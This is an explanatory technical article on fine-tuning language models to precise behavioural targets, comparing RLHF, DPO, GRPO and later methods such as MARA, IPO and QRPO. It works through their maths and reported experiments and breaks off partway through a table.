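# Training language models to exact behavioural targets, compared with preference-based fine-tuning

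## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what would a precise target be?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), given the text before it. Preference-based fine-tuning is a later stage of training in which developers adjust the network using judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. These judgements indicate which way to change the model's behaviour, but not by how much. A behavioural target is a stated, measurable requirement on what the model does, such as producing toxic text in at most one answer in a hundred, or simulating a coin that lands heads exactly half the time. Training a model to meet such a target requires a training signal that includes the target number.

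### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge collection of text and an optimiser adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then produced text about the governor of Florida and an executive order on federal funding, along with fragments of a calendar page. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

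Supervised fine-tuning does the first part of that conversion. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue next-token training on them, usually counting only the errors on the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to write replies rather than questions. Someone has to write those answers, but Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, for an open-ended request, a rater can often tell which of two replies is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. The third stage therefore trains on comparisons.

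Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern for preference-based fine-tuning with InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 other prompts, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The reinforcement learning stage used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the training signal is noisy as well as relative. Once the labels have been paid for, using them takes little computation. By the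 figures in Türkoğlu (2026), *Large Language Models*, the reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer, and the contractors supplied only rankings. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another depends on the gap between their scores:

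$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to choose either. If one scores a point higher, raters choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. To estimate the scores, developers build a reward model. They take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected.

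The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. So a reward model can score a rude answer below a polite one without containing any information about how many rude answers would be acceptable.

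### The RLHF objective

The language model in training is now a policy: a probability distribution over answers, given a prompt, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a charge for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: a large value keeps the policy near its starting point, a small one lets it chase reward. The charge exists because the reward model is a fitted approximation, trustworthy only for answers resembling those that people compared.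 It also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

The measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the policy gives them 90% and 10%. With the policy first, the divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms); with the reference model first, it is 0.51. Now let the policy drop the less likely answer altogether. The policy-first figure rises only to 0.69, while the other becomes infinite.

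RLHF uses the policy-first order, often called reverse KL. This heavily penalises the policy for giving answers that the reference model would almost never give, but only lightly for no longer giving answers that the reference model would give. Forward KL puts the data, or whatever distribution the model should imitate, first. Ordinary next-token training minimises forward KL, whose penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for something that does occur approaches zero. The difference may hardly matter for an assistant that needs one good reply, but it matters a great deal when the aim is to reproduce a whole spread of replies in the right proportions.

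### How the training step works

A language model picks discrete tokens, so developers can't differentiate the reward through the text it writes and use a policy-gradient method instead. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of answers that score above a baseline more probable and the tokens of answers that score below it less probable. An answer's advantage is its score minus the baseline. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the noise in the updates without changing their average.

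Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, gets the baseline from an additional network that estimates the expected reward at each point in the text. PPO also limits how much it changes the model on each batch, to keep a batch of lucky answers from changing it too much. It divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further doesn't increase the training objective.

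Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do without both the reward model and the sampling. The RLHF objective has an exact solution in closed form, and rearranging it expresses an answer's reward through the policy itself, as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO):

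$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each step of DPO training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order when its probabilities are compared with the reference model's. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%, though the experiments stopped at six billion parameters. DPO is simple, but it learns from pairs collected beforehand and gets no score for the answers the policy produces as it changes.

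### Group-relative advantages and verifiable rewards

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps the sampling and PPO's brake but drops the additional network. For each prompt the model writes a rollout group: $G$ answers, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The group supplies its own baseline, and every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage

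$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces five answers to a mathematics problem, and the three right answers earn 1 while the two wrong ones earn 0. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been +2 and the others' −0.5, so training would strongly reinforce the rare success. If all five answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

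Dividing by the standard deviation puts prompts with different reward ranges on one scale. It also means that multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change the advantages. A developer who combines two rewards, say one for quality and one for length, can change their relative weight, but cannot strengthen the overall training signal by scaling both up by the same factor.

The 1s and 0s in that example come from a verifiable reward, which a program or a known answer determines without a model of human preference. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, a program can determine the reward by running tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable rewards to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, with rules that checked the final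 answer and the output format. Lambert reports that many such projects switch off the KL penalty, which the original GRPO includes as a separate term in the loss.

Verifiable rewards have changed the role of preference training. Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes train separate specialist models, using a lot of reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. Preference data still shapes much of an assistant's style and tone, which no program can check. But a program can count words or tally how often a model said "heads", which makes it possible to train on many behavioural targets.

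### Five kinds of target

A target can be "precise" in several senses, and a method that works for one may be useless for another. In the table, $c(x,y)$ is 1 if an answer is toxic and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the permitted rate of toxic answers, and $q$ is a target distribution, the full set of output probabilities the model should reproduce.

| Kind of target | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average behaviour | Over all prompts, at most 1% of answers are toxic | $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[c(x,y)] \le d$ |
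| Limit on every input | No prompt at all draws a toxic answer more than 1% of the time | $\mathbb{E}_{y}[c(x,y)] \le d$ for every $x$ |
| Specified mix of outputs | On a request to flip a coin, the model says "heads" half the time | $\pi(y \mid x) = q(y \mid x)$ |
| Number stated in the prompt | A user asks for 150 words and gets 150 | $\operatorname{length}(y) = n$, with $n$ taken from $x$ |
| Written rule | "Never give a drug dose without advising a check with a pharmacist" | A judge finds that $y$ complies |

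A model can meet the limit on average behaviour and still break the limit that applies to each input. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally common prompts, 990 never produce a toxic answer and the other ten always do. The average is exactly 1%, which meets a 1% limit on average behaviour, but anyone who sends one of those ten prompts gets toxic text every time. The ten prompts are the violation tail, the small share of inputs on which a requirement fails worst.

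Unlike a limit, a specified mix can only be checked over many answers. "Heads" is a good reply to one request for a coin flip, and a fault shows only when the request is repeated many times. Whether a mix is the right target depends on the job. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which an assistant should know about but should not assert in half of its answers. A model that simulates the respondents to an opinion survey, however, should assert it in half.

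When the prompt specifies the number, the target changes from one request to the next, so a model that always writes 150 words has learned nothing useful. The example in Ouyang and colleagues is an upper limit, "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less". A written rule is the least exact of the five, since it can be no more exact than the judge's interpretation of it. Two careful judges might disagree about whether "consider asking a professional" counts as advising a check with a pharmacist, and their disagreement would end up in the training signal.

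### Stating a target, optimising for it, achieving it

A toy example in Lambert shows how the stated target, the training objective and the resulting behaviour can differ. A thermostat learns by trial and error to hold a room at 70°F, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of that. Training therefore optimises for time spent within that band, and the reward is the same at 68.5 as at 70. The room's actual temperature also depends on how fast the room heats and cools, and can only be known by measuring it.

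A user who asked InstructGPT for two paragraphs set an exact limit, but training did not directly optimise the model to meet it. The reward came from overall rankings, in which length was at most one consideration among many. InstructGPT still complied with explicit limits more often than GPT-3 did, but nothing in its training specified how often it should comply.

Optimising for exactly the right quantity does not guarantee success either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was based directly on whether the final answer was correct, which is about as close as training gets to the desired goal. Türkoğlu reports that its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, so more than a fifth of its answers were still wrong at the end.

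## Why does preference-based fine-tuning miss exact targets?

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse a certain class of request 95% of the time. The RLHF objective does not include that number. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO, and this solution determines the refusal rate that perfectly successful training would produce. That rate depends on the reference model, the reward differences and the coefficient $\beta$, and it varies from prompt to prompt.

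### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt, the two terms of the objective combine into one sum:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;=\; -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x)$, gives

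$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

and the objective becomes $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. To construct it, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

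The total $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis on the resulting formula:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Training shifts the log-odds between two answers by the reward gap over $\beta$, starting from wherever the reference model had them.

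### From a reward gap to a refusal rate

Suppose that, on one harmful request, all refusals earn the same reward and all compliant answers earn the same lower reward. The odds of refusal at the optimum are then the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of the gap over $\beta$. If the reference model refuses half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A 95% refusal rate means odds of 19 to 1, so the gap has to be $\ln 19 = 2.94$ times $\beta$, which is 0.294 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Other gaps miss the target, and so does the same gap from a different starting rate:

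| Reference refusal rate | Reward gap | Refusal rate at the optimum ($\beta = 0.1$) | $\beta$ that would give 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.294 | 95% | 0.100 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 82% | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 99.8% | 0.204 |
| 10% | 0.294 | 68% | 0.057 |

No single $\beta$ gives a 95% refusal rate on all four prompts. $\beta$ weights the divergence penalty but doesn't set a limit, so the refusal rate on each prompt settles where a further increase would add more to the penalty than to the reward. A developer could try many values and keep the one that gives 95% on average over a test set, but the rates on individual prompts would still lie well above and below that average. The developer would also have to repeat the search for a new reward model or reference model.

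The reward gap also reflects how often raters prefer one answer to another, rather than how often the model should give it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.294 means that raters choose the refusal in 57% of comparisons. If they choose it in 73%, the gap is 1, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the optimal policy almost always refuses, complying about once in 22,000 answers.

Real refusals also differ from one another in reward, so the refusal rate depends on how the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's refusals compares with the same average over its compliant answers. When $\beta$ is small, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate either average, which makes the refusal rate even harder to predict from typical rewards.

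### RLHF as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the closed-form optimum as a Bayesian update, where the reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. On this view, RLHF already trains the model towards a target distribution, but the developer has specified that target only indirectly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same interpretation to an agent's whole sequence of steps.

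The Bayesian view separates two tasks, defining the target distribution and getting the model to match it, and either can go wrong on its own. It also allows targets that don't start from a reward score. For a dialogue system that must never curse, Korbak and colleagues suggest a target with no reward scale or $\beta$. It gives zero probability to every text containing a curse and leaves all other texts in their original proportions.

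They also used this view to explain why RLHF needs the KL penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Maximising expected reward alone causes this collapse, so it would happen even with better exploration or a reward that captured human preferences perfectly.

### Why the optimum concentrates on few answers

GX-Chen and colleagues agree that RLHF matches a target distribution, but show that this target is often narrow. One reason is that an answer's probability under the target grows exponentially with its reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better answer is more than $10^{43}$ times as likely at the optimum when the KL penalty weight is $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse,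 because the optimum gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce. The proof is correct, but it allows an answer's probability to be as low as $10^{-43}$, too low for any user ever to see it.

When two answers have the same reward, the second term of the log-odds formula is zero, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose a reference model asked to flip a coin outputs "heads" 80% of the time, and a program gives every valid answer a reward of 1. The optimal policy still outputs "heads" four times as often as "tails". This affects verifiable rewards, which are usually the same for all correct answers.

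When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which is more probable after training. In one simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 0.75 to an answer that was likelier under the reference model and a reward of 1 to a less likely one. They predicted from the formula that the two would be equally probable at $\beta = 0.132$, and the trained policy switched from the likelier answer to the higher-reward one between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the shape of the optimum but is not a general fix, because answers with equal rewards still keep the ratio of their reference probabilities.

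GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. The true optimum would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless the base model almost never produced one of the numbers, something in the training process must have added to the collapse.

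Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mechanism. In expected reward, each outcome's reward counts in proportion to the outcome's current probability, so the gradient pushes hardest on outcomes that are already common. In their idealised model, the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

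where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 60% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the remaining 10%. With rewards of 1 and 0, both right answers have an advantage of 0.1, but the products are 0.06 and 0.03, so the commoner answer pulls ahead. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear and the advantages shrink.

Sinha and colleagues' theorem on collapse covers only expected reward without a KL penalty, although they call collapse inevitable and say the penalty merely opposes it. With the penalty, the optimum is again $\pi^*$, which preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only weakly. To counter collapse, they divide each reward by the share of the rollout group that reached the same outcome. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region, while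 the modified version covered all four.

### MARA: changing the reward to widen the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different change to the reward, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm picks as its anchor $z$ the one with the highest reference probability. Every good answer $y$ then receives the reward

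$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

and answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Substituting this into the closed-form optimum cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers become equally probable. In the coin example with $\beta = 0.1$, "tails" would receive a bonus of $0.1 \times \ln 4$, or about 0.14, and the optimum would be an even split.

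With MARA, many of the 1-or-2 runs reached a nearly uniform mix while still learning the required format. The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model, then scored its answers to separate test prompts with a second reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the reversed one, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.14 and 4.62 with the two versions of MARA, respectively. But a diversity measure based on the answers' meanings fell from 0.220 for the base model to 0.193 or lower for every trained model.

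The results in drug design were mixed too. On one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, but MARA's molecules covered fewer structurally separate groups (59 against 67). MARA gives equal probability to individual texts or molecules, so a hundred variants of one idea count as a hundred answers. It also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. MARA does show that a developer can build a desired distribution into the reward, though a 70/30 split would need a different formula from an even one.

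### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

The log-odds formula also implies that the answer raters prefer can remain less likely than the one they reject. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.20. If the reward gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of preferred to rejected by $e^2 = 7.39$. The ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.37, so the rejected answer is still almost three times as likely. The preferred answer would become more likely than the rejected one only if $\beta$ were below about 0.33.

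Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that the two methods are equivalent only if, for every training pair, the reference model's log-odds in favour of the preferred answer are greater than minus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. This condition ensures that the RLHF optimum makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. They argue that when the condition fails, DPO optimises improvement over the reference model, while RLHF optimises something else. The DPO loss can fall even while the preferred answer remains less likely than the rejected one. In the example above, moving the ratio from 1:20 to 1:3 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.33.

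Their theorem is open to dispute. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, the algebra that turns the RLHF optimum into the DPO loss holds whichever answer is likelier. In the example, the log-odds rise by 2 and $\beta$ is 0.5, so DPO's implied preference is $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, which is how often raters would choose the preferred answer if the reward gap were 1. The RLHF optimum therefore fits the preference data perfectly even though it breaks the condition. Given enough comparisons, including the 27% that went the other way, the DPO loss is lowest at that same point. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same stopping rule, under which DPO raises an answer's probability only while its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model implies.

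To prove that DPO and RLHF diverge, Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF optimum, slightly raise the log-odds of the preferred answer in one pair, and show that the DPO loss falls. The proof doesn't use the violated condition at this step, so the same step would apply to pairs that satisfy it. The loss falls because the proof counts only comparisons that the preferred answer won. If a dataset has a single label for each pair, the loss does keep falling as the log-odds rise, and DPO can go far beyond the RLHF optimum. The cause would then be one-sided data, regardless of which answer the reference model favoured.

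Yang and colleagues also found that their condition failed for 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and $\beta = 0.1$. The reward gap over $\beta$ averaged only 0.20, while the reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the failures were roughly the pairs in which the preferred answer was less likely from the start. Length alone can cause that, since each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. The average reward gap was therefore only 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean that raters were almost indifferent. The reward scores were probably not on the scale that the theory assumes.

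None of these objections affects the worked example. Neither RLHF nor DPO guarantees that the preferred answer will become more likely than the rejected one, and neither sets a target probability for it. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a margin intended to guarantee at least that the preferred answer is more likely.

### When both answers become less likely

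DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Suppose each answer starts at 20%, and training lowers the preferred one to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The ratio rises from 1 to 10 and the loss falls, but 29 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the comparison. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both probabilities fell when a small model was trained on Anthropic's preference data, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both fell on test data as well.

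In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, a fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, and tracked where the lost probability went. They trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

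Razin and colleagues attribute the preferred answer's loss of probability to how the model represents words. Each token has a vector, and a DPO update raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected one's. If "No" is preferred to "Never", subtraction removes the large part their vectors share. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and the update can make a word with the opposite meaning more likely. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal representations to score how similar the preferred and rejected answers were. The higher the score of a group of training pairs, the more probability the preferred answers lost.

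*From r to Q* (2024) gives another reason to expect the log-probability of preferred answers to fall. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on these answers before DPO begins, so the answers resemble its typical output. Changing the model's output distribution can only lower the average log-probability of outputs sampled from the original model, because the average change is minus a KL divergence. This can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in base models without this fine-tuning.

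The same researchers tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, without aiming for an exact rate. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself, labelled refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the requests, both sampled answers were refusals, so training mostly compared one refusal with another and moved probability away from both. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised term to the loss also raised them, but by less.

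### When "better" is all one wants

For many uses, missing an exact target does no harm. Someone who asks for a translation wants one good translation. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the best output in such tasks. If a mathematics problem has one right answer, the aim is to concentrate on that answer. Preference training also improves models on the measures it is meant to improve. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational answers, from 14.2% to 24.6%, even though the condition failed on nearly half the training pairs. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement may often be harmless there.

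Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to care about the distribution even when the user needs only one answer. The spread of probability across answers indicates how uncertain the model is, and the most likely answer is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

Training for "better" answers without a limit also works only while the reward tracks quality. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a controlled 2023 experiment in which the learned reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. The score from a stronger "gold" reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell. Their own method, which hedges against errors in the reward model, reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO. Even a developer who only wants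 better answers therefore has to decide when to stop training, and cannot tell this from the learned reward.

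## Can preference methods be changed to aim at a fixed value?

With one label per pair, the DPO loss has no built-in stopping point. Several later methods add one by setting a numerical target. Some set the gap that should separate two answers, while Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) computes how much more or less likely each individual answer should become. These methods keep most of DPO's simplicity because the developer can train on a fixed set of answers with an ordinary loss.

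### A finite gap between two answers

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, its objective replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison, and leads to this loss for each pair:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

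IPO's squared error penalises overshooting as well as undershooting. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target margin is 5, so the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If raters disagree, opposite labels partly cancel. When 73% of them choose one answer, the loss is lowest once the ratio has grown by a factor of 10. With the same pair and $\beta$, the DPO optimum is a factor of 22,000. IPO changes the ratio less because it uses the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1, whereas DPO uses a Bradley–Terry reward, which has no upper limit.

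IPO's margin is still measured relative to the reference model's probability ratio between the preferred and rejected answers. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly. With $\beta = 0.1$, this happens whenever the reference model makes the rejected answer more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one, and a factor of 148 is small for two long texts. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO controls only the ratio, so the probability of either answer can drift far from its reference value.

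REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) gives each pair of answers its own margin. It requires a reward score for both answers, and it trains the model so that the change in log-odds between them equals the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is a 20-fold change in the odds when the rewards differ by 0.3 and a 2.7-fold change when they differ by 0.1, though both pairs would get the same preference label.

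Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), from Contextual AI, addresses drift in the likelihood of individual answers. If both answers are better than what the model already writes, both should become more likely, the preferred one by more. If the model's own output falls between them in quality, the preferred answer should become more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the model's output is better than both, both should become less likely, the rejected one by more. The APO-zero variant suits the middle case, and APO-down suits a model that is already better than its data. Both variants control the direction of change but don't specify its size. Contextual AI reported about twice the improvement of conventional DPO training on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, but that comparison also changed the training data, because a second model had made small revisions to existing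 answers to create cleaner pairs.

### Why a single answer has no easy target

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, set out to give every answer a target without needing a second answer for comparison. Taking logarithms of the closed-form RLHF optimum gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

If developers knew the right-hand side, they could train the model by ordinary regression, computing the value for each answer and adjusting the model until the left-hand side matched. The obstacle is the normalising constant $Z(x)$, a sum over every text the model could write. DPO and REBEL compare two answers, so $Z(x)$ cancels, but the absolute level for each answer is lost too. DPO may therefore lower the probability of one answer in a pair even when both are better than the model's usual output.

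The constant is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, where $r$ is an answer's reward, so it could be estimated by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. Matrenok and colleagues calculated how many samples this would take if the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with $\beta = 0.1$. Most of the average then comes from answers with rewards about ten standard deviations above the mean, which the reference model produces roughly once in $10^{23}$ attempts. Their formula gives about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, which they put at around $10^{40}$, though it is closer to $10^{43}$.

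That figure depends on the spread of the rewards relative to $\beta$. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a few thousand samples would be enough to estimate the constant to within about 10%. But developers often set $\beta$ well below 0.1, which increases the number of samples needed.

### Replacing the reward with its rank

QRPO changes the reward so that nobody has to estimate the constant. An answer's new reward is its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher:

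$$R_q(x,y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big]$$

An answer that scores at least as well as 90% of the reference model's answers gets 0.9. Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that ties are rare. The constant is therefore the average of $e^{t/\beta}$ over that interval:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

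It is the same for every prompt. Putting it into the regression gives the QRPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R_q(x,y) - \beta\log Z_q - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Before training, the developer samples answers to each prompt from the reference model (Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20) and scores them. A training answer's estimated quantile is the share of these sampled answers that score no higher than it does.

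With $\beta = 0.1$, the constant is $0.1 \times (e^{10} - 1)$, or about 2,203. An answer's probability should therefore change by a factor of $e^{10 R_q}/2{,}203$:

| Quantile of the answer | Target probability compared with the reference model |
|---|---|
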